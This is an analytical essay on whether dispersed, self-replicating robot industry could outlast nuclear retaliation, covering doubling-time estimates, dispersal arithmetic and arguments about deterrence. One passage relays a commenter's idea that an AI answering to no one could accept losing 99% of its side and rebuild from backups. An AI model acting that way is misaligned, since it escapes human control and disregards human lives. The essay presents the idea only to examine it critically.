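# Dispersed self-replicating robotic industry and what nuclear retaliation could still destroy

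## What nuclear retaliation threatens, and how self-replicating industry might blunt it

Nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack, which is why nuclear-armed states put missiles in submarines, on trucks and under thick concrete. Strategists call nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked a second strike. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two analysts of AI and nuclear strategy, Lalwani called the ability to carry out a second strike the central pillar of deterrence. If two nuclear powers can each still do "unacceptable damage" to the other after being attacked, neither has much to gain by striking first.

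Russia is one example in the interview, which the 80,000 Hours podcast published. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet on matters it cares about enough, Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation, which limits how much the United States can make it do. According to the interview, the stakes of AI competition depend on whether that limit survives. The winner would still have to be careful around nuclear-armed adversaries unless AI undermined deterrence, in which case one state could coerce all the others. Ordinary wealth has not freed the United States from this limit, but some writers on rapid AI progress suspect that an industry run by robots, spread over many places and able to rebuild itself, might.

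### The targets

In a nuclear strike, counterforce targets are the enemy's weapons and the means of using them. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a successful counterforce strike as one that destroys almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines, so that the attacker escapes unacceptable damage in return. Countervalue targets are the cities, people and industry that the enemy state would hate to lose. An article in War on the Rocks uses "countervalue" only for the deliberate targeting of population. It also warns that the two categories overlap, since many counterforce targets are in cities, and that a state that chooses not to target the enemy's weapons need not target its people instead. The wider sense of "countervalue" is more useful for a question about factories because it covers both people and industry, which a retaliating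 state could threaten separately.

How states now divide their warheads among such targets is partly secret and much disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) links the renewed dispute to China's nuclear buildup, Russia's nuclear threats and NATO's response to them.

Damage limitation is anything that reduces the harm a state would suffer from an enemy's nuclear weapons. A counterforce strike destroys warheads before launch, missile defence destroys them in flight, and shelters and dispersal reduce the damage each one does when it lands. Fast rebuilding would come after the explosions and would only shorten how long the damage lasts.

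In the 1960s the US defence department tried to quantify unacceptable damage. It called its goal assured destruction, and defence secretary Robert McNamara's best-known benchmark was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in a second strike. A report on the US nuclear war plan from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, presents his calculations for an American attack on the Soviet Union and for a Soviet attack on the United States. Both group the targets into a single "urban/industrial" class. This was practical because workers lived near the plants, so a warhead that fell on a city would hit both.

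Leitenberg, in a paper on US counterforce weapons, explains why such damage calculations were easy. Large urban populations and infrastructure barely move, so an analyst could assume a stable number of fixed, vulnerable targets, match them to the deliverable weapons and calculate the damage. Leitenberg calls the target set "more or less a constant", so the result depends on the attacker's arsenal. Self-replicating industry would undermine this assumption because the number of industrial targets would grow from one war plan to the next, and would start growing again after a war. It would also separate industry from population, which McNamara's benchmark combined, because factories without workers do not need to be near cities.

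### Industry that builds more of itself

Self-replicating industry is a set of factories, mines, power plants and robots that together can build more of every member of the set without human labour. No single robot has to be able to copy itself. Nobody has built such an industry.

The idea of self-replicating industry is older than the current interest in AI. In 1981, Freitas described a lunar factory that could build additional production machinery unaided. Because it would make new machines and also the machines that make machines, its capacity would grow at an increasing rate. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has had considerable influence on how people in AI companies picture the future, gives the economic version in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Today a country that adds factories without adding workers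 gets less and less from each new factory. If robots and AI systems do the work, the industrial system can produce every input it uses, including labour, and its productive capacity doubles at a regular interval, the doubling time (T). Shulman thinks T could fall to months, an estimate that is open to challenge and on which a great deal depends.

Automation short of this would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, places "fully autonomous robot factories" after a phase in which AI systems direct human workers. Output might grow very fast in that earlier phase, but an enemy could still stop it by killing the workers. A robot factory that has to import its chips is similarly vulnerable to losing its supply. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts, materials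 and energy that a replicating system can make for itself. Even a system with 99% closure stops growing if it can't get the remaining 1% from outside.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose one state, the leading state, has an industry of this kind, and a nuclear-armed rival hopes to deter it by threatening a second strike. The argument that the industry blunts this threat depends on four premises.

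1. Retaliation deters by the lasting loss it can inflict.
2. The leading state can spread its automated industry over more independent sites than the arriving warheads can destroy.
3. What survives regrows the rest quickly.
4. The leading state can protect its population, or the loss of the population does not decide the matter.

Premise 1 depends mostly on the word "lasting." McNamara's percentages measured how much a strike would destroy, but not how long it would stay destroyed. Someone who accepts premise 1 thinks duration is what a government ought to care about, so losing half its factories for eighteen months is a far smaller loss than losing them for a generation. This is plausible as economics but less certain as psychology, because a government may dread the day of the strike itself, or what its other enemies would do during the eighteen months.

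Premise 1 also addresses only half of deterrence, the size of the loss. The other half is whether the rival would actually fire. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the example of Ukraine, where the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk Russian retaliation. Regrowth changes how much the leading state would lose if the rival fired, but has little effect on whether the rival would fire.

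Premise 2 compares the number of independent sites with the number of arriving warheads. An independent site can keep producing after the other sites are lost and, in the strongest case, can copy itself. A thousand assembly halls that all depend on one plant for parts do not count as a thousand independent sites. Arriving warheads are those left after the leading state has destroyed some on the ground and intercepted others. Counterforce and missile defence therefore help make premise 2 true even where they stop far too few warheads to end deterrence by themselves.

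Spreading factories out to protect them is an old proposal with little record of being carried out. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that dispersal can reduce damage, but reports little evidence that the Soviet Union had made it national policy. The study quotes a Soviet civil-defence text that favoured dispersal, chiefly because it would speed up economic development. Automated factories might also disperse for commercial reasons if they do best near cheap solar power and ore rather than near workers, but this is speculative because no such economy exists.

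Premise 3 depends on how much capacity survives. The surviving fraction (s) is the share of productive capacity still working after the strike, and the regrowth time is the time from the strike until capacity returns to its earlier level. If 1% survives and doubles steadily, regrowth takes between six and seven doublings. That is about seven months if capacity doubles every month and about thirty-three years if it doubles every five years, so premise 3 can be trivially true or plainly false depending on the doubling time. Premise 3 also assumes that nobody interrupts the regrowth, but an enemy with warheads in reserve could hit the surviving capacity again.

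Premise 4 is that either the leading state can protect its people or their loss does not decide the matter. The first claim depends on shelters, missile defence and where people live, and the second depends on what the rulers want. Robot-run factories do not directly support either claim. They mean that the war economy could carry on without the population, but not that the rulers would accept losing the population.

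The argument could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion, that retaliation can no longer lastingly destroy industry, follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. The rival's missiles could still flatten any factory they reached and kill tens of millions of people, so by McNamara's benchmark the rival would have lost the industrial half of its threat but kept the threat to the population. The strong conclusion, that retaliation no longer deters, requires all four premises. The weak conclusion is easily mistaken for the strong one, partly because half a century of talk about "urban/industrial" targets has made people and industry sound like a single thing.

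Deterrence involves weighing what a state might gain against what it might lose, so removing part of the loss could change the decision in a close case even if most of the loss remained. It is hard to say how many cases would be close when the state could still lose its population.

### Who argues for it

This argument appears in very little of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons. Nearly all of that literature is about whether AI could help a state find, disable or shoot down a rival's weapons before any warhead lands. If that worked, the strong conclusion would follow without regrowth, because there would be no damage to recover from.

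In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six things an attacker must achieve at once: prevent the defender from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome the taboo on nuclear use. Each has been possible in principle but too expensive in practice. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, for example, the attacker cannot afford enough interceptors. Pimpale expects AI to automate most aerospace design and engineering by the mid-2030s and to cut such costs roughly tenfold. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the leading state could build enough to outnumber the missiles. He notes that his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, so it does not depend on self-replicating industry either.

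Goldstein and Salib report a similar claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure about this because the weapons are technologically primitive and not connected to networks, submarines hide in a very large and noisy ocean, and states that saw the threat coming would harden their forces further.

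Shulman comes closer, because he starts from the same fast-doubling industry. His argument rests on how much equipment such an industry could produce. Once production has grown by several orders of magnitude, a state can build thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile, and as many very small drones to slip behind the rival's lines and find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. He thinks this might be "no contest" against an opponent one or two years behind, meaning that the leader could disarm the rival without suffering or inflicting significant casualties. He describes this as "fundamentally breaking down deterrence", and explicitly distinguishes it from coming out of a mutual catastrophe less badly ruined. Fast growth matters here because it builds the arsenal before the war, whereas in the regrowth argument it would matter afterwards. The two arguments are compatible,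 though a reader who accepts Shulman's has less need of the other.

Regrowth after retaliation matters to someone who believes self-replicating industry will grow but doubts that an attacker can disarm the enemy's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post on three ways to overcome a nuclear deterrent, takes roughly this position. The first way is a "splendid" first strike that destroys the enemy's weapons or its command system. The post considers this unlikely to work on its own, because camouflage and decoys are cheap and the attacker would have to use warheads on large stretches of ocean to be confident of destroying the submarines.

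Missile defence is little better. By the post's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and a rival could use the years of construction to build more warheads or find other ways of delivering them, including torpedoes and smuggling. The remaining method is slow coercion, in which the leader takes one concession at a time while trying not to provoke a launch, but nobody can predict which demand would provoke one. The post accepts that the methods might work in combination, since missile defence would then only have to stop what a first strike missed, but it still concludes that an AI-led United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent.

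The post discusses self-replicating factories in its section on Russia. It describes the United States and China covering their interiors with these factories while Russia, with almost no AI industry, becomes economically irrelevant and perhaps collapses like the Soviet Union. The factories matter here because they let other countries outgrow Russia. The argument doesn't depend on the factories' ability to recover from a Russian strike.

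A commenter on the post added that AI can make a country much less sensitive to a second strike, because the AI's owners can disperse its infrastructure and restore any AIs that an attack "killed" from backups or surviving copies. An AI could therefore accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed, since the surviving 1% could rebuild and then expand unopposed.

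The comment is short and open to interpretation. Its main example is software. An AI system is data, and copying data to a bunker costs almost nothing, so a nuclear strike is a poor way to delete it. But if the strike wrecks the data centres and power stations, the backup cannot run until someone builds new ones, which takes mines, chip plants and time. The comment covers all of this with the word "rebuild". Backups make it likely that the knowledge of how to run the industry would survive, but whether the industry itself would come back depends on premises 2 and 3.

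The comment also shifts from a country that has become less sensitive to damage to an AI that could be "fine" with losing almost everything. Premise 4 is the hardest premise to meet for a country, but it is hardly an issue for an AI that answers to no one and has no citizens. For such an AI, the strong conclusion nearly follows if the other premises hold. The post's writer replied that states that care about their civilians are much easier to threaten.

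The scenario also requires the enemy to be completely destroyed. This means the leading state must have won a nuclear war outright, which is close to the disarming strike that the post had just called unlikely. If the rival still has even a few submarines at sea, the surviving 1% has to rebuild under attack or the threat of it.

A variant puts the industry in space, out of reach of a nuclear attack. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anybody. He deliberately sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop it, but commenters on the post considered it. One thought that such an economic lead would bring a technological lead large enough to remove other states' second-strike capability, but called this speculative.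 Another imagined that the United States had grown to between 70% and 99% of the world economy and become a power in space. Fifty years after the burst of AI-driven growth, the commenter argued, a nuclear attack on the country would barely matter, because most of its industry and many of its people would be off the planet.

This version relies much less on regrowth, because warheads aimed at the Earth would miss most of the industry and leave comparatively little to replace. The emigrants also partly meet premise 4. However, nuclear-armed rivals would have to leave the industry undisturbed for decades while it grew. Shulman's timetable for the same expansion is far shorter. An industry that doubles twelve times in a year ends the year 4,096 times as large, and he imagines a state with a one-year lead whose robots are already on the Moon and the asteroids when the others catch up. At that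 point he is concerned with who gets the natural resources, and he assumes that trying to dislodge the robots by force would fail because the first mover would have so much more equipment.

Parts of the argument date back to at least the late 1990s, when Mark Gubrud's conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* considered military production by self-replicating molecular machines or by fully automated factories run by advanced AI. Gubrud expected local production from local materials to displace much of world trade, which is the economic setting that premise 2 requires. He also stated half of premise 4, as a point about military engineering, when he dismissed an engineered plague as a decisive weapon, remarking that it would be useless for overcoming an enemy "who doesn't depend on people to run his war machine anyway".

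Gubrud thought automated production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, since each would fear being the slower to rearm. He also thought nuclear weapons would in time become vulnerable to new forms of attack, but he expected them to remain "a powerful deterrent" until the new technology was very refined. Even after that, he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal.

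## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Premise 3, that the surviving industry quickly regrows the rest, depends heavily on the doubling time. Nobody can measure the doubling time, because no self-replicating industry exists. Researchers instead use data on ordinary factories to estimate how fast those factories could multiply if they didn't need human workers.

### Why the workforce limits growth today

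Economists usually explain output by three inputs: capital (machines, tools and buildings), labour and ideas. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and explosive growth, gives the standard reasoning that a country which doubles all its inputs should double its output, because it could build a copy of every existing factory. The country can get more machines by reinvesting its output, but it can't get more workers that way.

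In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In his view, rich countries reinvest so little because extra machines would stand idle without people to run them. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder argues that growth could then compound without any further inventions.

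### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder estimates how fast such growth could be using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. A statistical office asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and compiles the answers into a table showing, for example, how much steel and electricity go into a dollar's worth of cars. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to project American steel requirements for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

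The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth that a given set of production methods allows, if the economy reinvests everything it makes. In a toy economy, a steel mill and a machine shop use the same kind of machine. Each machine in the mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the shop builds two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each new one.

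With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each industry. The mill then makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shop to build 100 machines. The economy therefore builds new machines at a rate of 100% of its stock per year, a growth rate of 1.0. Because new machines start building others before the year ends, the stock doubles in about eight months. In general, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

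A worse split slows growth. With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the shop, the economy builds only 40 machines a year and leaves 1,200 tonnes of steel unused. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate under the best split.

If each machine needs an operator and there are only 100 human workers, growth stops at 100 machines. If robots operate the machines instead, and each robot takes a fifth as much steel and shop time to build as a machine, growth continues, but the rate falls from 1.0 to 0.83. The rate drops by another 0.1 if a tenth of the equipment wears out each year.

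A real economy has hundreds of industries, but the bookkeeping is the same. Let x be the list of each industry's output, A the table of materials the industries use up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment each industry needs per unit of output. In steady growth at rate g, output has to cover all three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

For tables like these, all industries can expand together at only one rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, and only one mix of industries sustains it.

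### Doubling in about a year with present methods

Binder did this calculation for the United States in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. He used 2017 government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, and data on each sector's equipment and how quickly it wears out. He assumed that machines can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

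The result depends on how many hours the equipment runs. At "emergency" utilisation, plants operate around the clock as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling. At 168 hours a week, the theoretical ceiling, they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Each row of the table keeps the adjustments from the rows above it.

| Adjustment | Growth per year, emergency | Doubling time | Growth per year, 168 hours a week | Doubling time |
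|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost something | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.55 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to enter service | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

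The cost of replacing workers with robots and computers makes surprisingly little difference to the growth rate. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers. These are guesses, and the estimate of computing needs behind the server figure has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. But when he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth before the later adjustments falls only to 0.46 a year, so the economy still doubles in 18 months. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the work of copying an economy is putting up buildings and making machines, so construction grows from under 5% of the economy to almost 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%.

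Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. At today's interest rates, a two-year wait adds about a tenth to the cost of a factory. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have doubled more than twice in that time if used elsewhere. Binder assumes that materials wait an average of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders don't need the last materials until the end, so six months corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

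The bottom row comes from a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and consuming later. Binder's later essay gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He expects countries to reinvest more than half because they compete. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other. A leading state that feared nuclear war would have this reason to reinvest more, and perhaps stronger ones.

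The headline figures are weaker on energy supply. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. He therefore also models a fully electric economy. At projected 2030 costs and emergency utilisation, and before any delays or consumption, this economy would double in 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage (a growth rate of 0.45 a year), or in 17 months on nuclear power (0.50 a year).

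The third row of the table is meant to cover the move away from fossil fuels, but its rate of 0.70 is well above either electric figure. The 1.2-year doubling time therefore looks too optimistic for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels. In the later essay, Binder puts the electric economy's doubling time closer to two years than one. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the copy of Part 1 on the forum LessWrong, objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

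Metals slow growth much less. Copper is the most limiting of the bulk metals, since miners have already used up most of the rich ore. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, ore grades would approach the point where copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and extraction becomes vastly more expensive. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the main ingredient of a fast-growing economy, is abundant.

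Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data, to check whether the American result was a fluke. The doubling times range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, where the data are unreliable. This supports the claim that modern industry in general could reproduce itself in a year or two. The comparison doesn't test the assumption of full automation, because the calculation makes the same assumption for every country.

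The von Neumann rate also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how the existing economy could start an automated sector that eventually outgrows it.

Part 3, *Going faster*, relaxes the assumption that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder reports that older American tables give faster growth than recent ones. When he also removes equipment that only benefits human workers, the growth rate at emergency utilisation rises to 1.15 a year, which means doubling in about seven months, but this version still burns fossil fuels. Switching it to solar power cuts the rate to 0.48, well below the 0.79 that Part 1 gives for a fossil-fuelled economy without these changes. By Binder's numbers, then, replacing oil and gas with solar power slows growth more than redesigning the economy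 around robots speeds it up, unless solar power improves.

### Faster doublings through experience

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also arrive at about a year in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the Forethought paper that describes growth in three stages. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instruction could double workers' productivity, better management could triple firms' productivity, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Compounding growth begins in the second stage, when robots replace the manual workers. In the third, very small machines build things at the scale of molecules.

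For the second stage, they start from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to just under half the value of its physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce the equivalent of that capital. They expect skilled AI control to cut this time by a factor of two to four and, after allowing for slow construction, estimate about a year or less.

Their other method starts with what a robot could earn. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it could earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns back its price in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer spreads the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the factories must double too, and their cost must be recovered in one year rather than ten. Rushed construction adds further costs. These corrections lengthen the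 doubling time to between one and two years, but savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

The paper is a self-described rough research note, and its estimates are inconsistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while an appendix concludes with "a few years". Its agreement with Binder is also not strong independent confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value, and Binder's series grew out of a project Arnscheidt had worked on.

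They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, so manufacturers can expand production of one product quickly even with human workers. But those industries drew on a much larger economy for their steel, machine tools and electricity, whereas a self-replicating industry has to expand all its suppliers at the same pace.

The paper differs most clearly from Binder's Part 1 in its forecast that the doublings will speed up. Manufacturers tend to get better at making something as they make more of it, which lowers its cost, a pattern economists call an experience curve. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same industry can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. The speed-up therefore depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. Historically, it has taken one to two and a half for computer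 hardware, two to ten for energy technologies and about three for the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to take between one and five for robots.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and that after every three doublings the cost drops by half, which also halves the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After 12 doublings, less than six years from the start, the industry is about 4,000 times its original size and the next doubling takes just over three weeks. If it takes five doublings to halve the cost, reaching the same speed requires more than nine years and a millionfold expansion. If it takes one doubling, reaching that speed requires under two years and a sixteenfold expansion.

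Whether the industry could regrow very fast therefore depends on how large it is when the war begins. A robot industry in its third year may still double only about once a year. It would double every few weeks only after an enormous expansion, which a rival would have had years to notice.

The experience curves come from industries run by people, usually over decades, and they become less reliable the further one extends them. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could multiply a billionfold before sunlight runs short. Depending on the curve they choose, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last is plainly impossible. They add that the curves describe robots, while the factories and other machines may improve more slowly and so slow the growth of the whole industry.

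### Payback times and living things

Shulman bases his estimate of months on how quickly the main parts of the system (chips, robots and solar panels) pay for themselves, and on how quickly animals and plants reproduce.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, worth about $260,000 a year, and so pays for itself in six weeks. A server pays for itself in about a week. But the robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if a factory has room to make it. A short payback on one part shows that this part will not be the bottleneck, but once the existing factories are full, the industry has to build more, and doubling takes as long as reproducing the whole supply chain.

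Energy is the most likely bottleneck among the basic industries, and Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines it in detail. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about a week, even if making everything else takes no energy. By Binder's calculation, solar power built with present technology has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with less than a month each for steel and machine tools.

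Much of a modern solar panel's weight is there to make it last for decades outdoors. An industry that doubles every few months would not need that durability, because each batch of panels would soon be a small share of the total. Binder therefore sketches a system built to last a year. The panels are plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, rolled out on the ground and held down with steel staples, and the batteries store energy by converting iron ore to iron. Even with overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the factories that make it and the delays in building them, Binder puts its shortest possible doubling time at 16 days. For other versions of the design, the figure ranges from ten days to a month.

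This makes it physically possible for the power supply to double in weeks, but not yet for a whole economy to do so. In the version of Binder's model where the economy doubles in seven months, making energy free only shortens the doubling time to between five and six months, because steelworks and machine shops then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require an equally drastic redesign of those industries and many others. Binder thinks that production of robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could be harder to speed up than energy production.

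Some of the design also remains unproven. Nobody yet makes its type of solar cell on a large scale, and a catalyst in the battery has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Thin plastic on open ground would also burn or tear easily, a serious drawback for an industry that is supposed to recover from a nuclear attack. An industry designed to grow as fast as possible may therefore be easier to destroy than one designed for durability.

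Biology shows that complicated moving things can copy themselves in days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought gives more relevant examples in animals with brains, muscles and senses. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions.

However, a fruit fly starts with food that other organisms have already made, while a robot industry starts with ore, rock and sunlight. Algae do start from sunlight and simple chemicals, and the fastest double in a couple of hours. But as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity, move energy over long distances or hold up a large structure. Living things show that physics allows fast replication, but they are little help in predicting how soon engineers, human or artificial, could build an industry that replicates as fast and can also make missiles, ships and power stations.

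### Reasons to expect slower growth

All these estimates assume full automation. Binder says that current AI systems are "not close" to doing everything a human worker can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He expects AI that masters all remote work to handle physical work too, because people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled jobs since the 1940s, from moving radioactive material to surgery. His argument is reasonable as far as the machinery goes, because these examples show that robot arms are good enough when a competent operator controls them. They don't show when AI will be that competent, or how reliably it would run a mine or a chip plant with nobody on site.

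In a reply under Part 1, Binder, posting as djbinder, added that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers has already succeeded, and that AI workers need computing power comparable to that of a human brain. He wrote that if they needed a thousand times more, this could slow growth considerably, though he expects the amount needed would soon fall.

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, but Binder thinks this would matter less than it seems, because workers freed from other tasks could move into them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

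This is a strong reply for peacetime growth if workers can retrain. It doesn't help with regrowth after a nuclear strike, because if people still do 5% of the tasks, an enemy could halt the economy by killing them.

Chips attracted the most discussion on LessWrong. One commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* had long thought that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because the industry is extremely complicated and new plants take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long delays by starting more plants. But he acknowledged that he had not studied this in detail, and that a chip bottleneck might not be visible in his tables because chips are grouped into a larger sector.

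The objection reflects a general weakness of input-output analysis. The tables record average purchases in dollars, so a machine that accounts for a tiny share of spending barely shows up in them, even if only one company knows how to make it and a shortage could delay everything that depends on it.

Another commenter asked who would buy all the output, since people don't need a new car every other day. Others answered that arms races and large ideological projects can absorb any amount of production. For a state preparing to survive a nuclear war, demand is hardly a problem, because the government wants the additional factories.

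Governments could also slow growth. Binder accepts that regulation will delay the spread of robots but doubts that regulation could stop them permanently. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. An agreement between the two would also have to stop every other country from building or importing the technology. Binder's argument is persuasive about permanent bans, but delays would also slow growth. A safety rule that kept new factories idle for six months would lengthen the doubling time even if every country eventually allowed robots.

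Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, put its contribution at about 1% of American GDP over a decade, though Binder objects that this estimate roughly holds AI at its 2023 abilities. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats such forecasts as predictions that full automation will not happen, because the production data imply rapid growth if it does.

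That moves the disagreement from economics to technology, where much of it belongs. But an economist might also accept that full automation is possible and still expect it to arrive piecemeal, with each remaining human task, permit or scarce machine limiting growth for a while. Binder's calculation shows how fast an economy could grow once it had overcome all these obstacles, but not how likely it is to overcome them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

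### Robot production today

The robot industry is growing far below these rates. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, growing about 12% a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Even that estimate is generous, because it includes about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots and 19,000 of its smaller Nao robots, which mostly greet and entertain people. It also includes 53,000 social and companion robots from an industry survey, some of which Davidson and Hadshar probably counted twice.

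Prices are closer to what the models assume. In August 2026 Binder put the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500, and reported that Tesla was aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Both figures are below the $30,000 robot price in his calculation, but neither machine can yet do the work of the labourer that robot replaces. The best robots of 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but for most of that time engineers had to program every movement in advance.

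In Binder's model, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years if AI that could do all human work arrived now. No factory today builds a copy of itself, and the machine tools that would make the first large generation of robots are in short supply.

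## How spreading industry over many sites changes what warheads can destroy

Even an industry that doubles every few weeks can regrow only if some of its sites survive the strike, as premise 2 requires. Simple arithmetic shows how much protection dispersal would give, and Germany and the United States both tried dispersing industry on a smaller scale.

### The surviving fraction

Imagine a country whose whole industry consists of N independent sites, all with the same capacity. W warheads arrive, and each destroys its target with probability p, which is below 1 because some warheads miss or fail to explode. If there are at least as many sites as warheads, the rival does best to aim every warhead at a different site. On average it destroys pW of them, so the surviving fraction is

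s = 1 − pW/N

If the warheads outnumber the sites, the rival can aim several at each. A site survives k warheads only if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The table shows what happens when 1,000 warheads arrive and p is 0.8.

| Sites | Warheads aimed at each site | Sites destroyed, on average | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 480 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 20% |
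| 2,000 | 1 for every 2 sites | 800 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1 for every 10 sites | 800 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 1 for every 100 sites | 800 | 99.2% |

If the country has 1,000 or more sites, the strike destroys about 800 of them, so the share of industry lost shrinks as the number of sites grows. The country needs 1,600 sites to keep half its capacity, 8,000 to keep 90%, and 80,000 to keep 99%.

If the warheads fail independently, 1,000 of them will almost always destroy between 760 and 840 sites, so chance would rarely move the result far from the average. A fault common to the whole arsenal would matter far more, because it would lower p for every warhead at once.

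In the first row, the rival fires all its warheads without seeing the results, so it wastes many on sites it has already destroyed. If it could check the damage after each salvo and aim only at the surviving sites, it would need about 625 warheads, on average, to destroy all 500. With 10,000 sites, checking would hardly help, because the rival would run out of warheads long before it had fired at every site.

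### When a few sites hold most of the capacity

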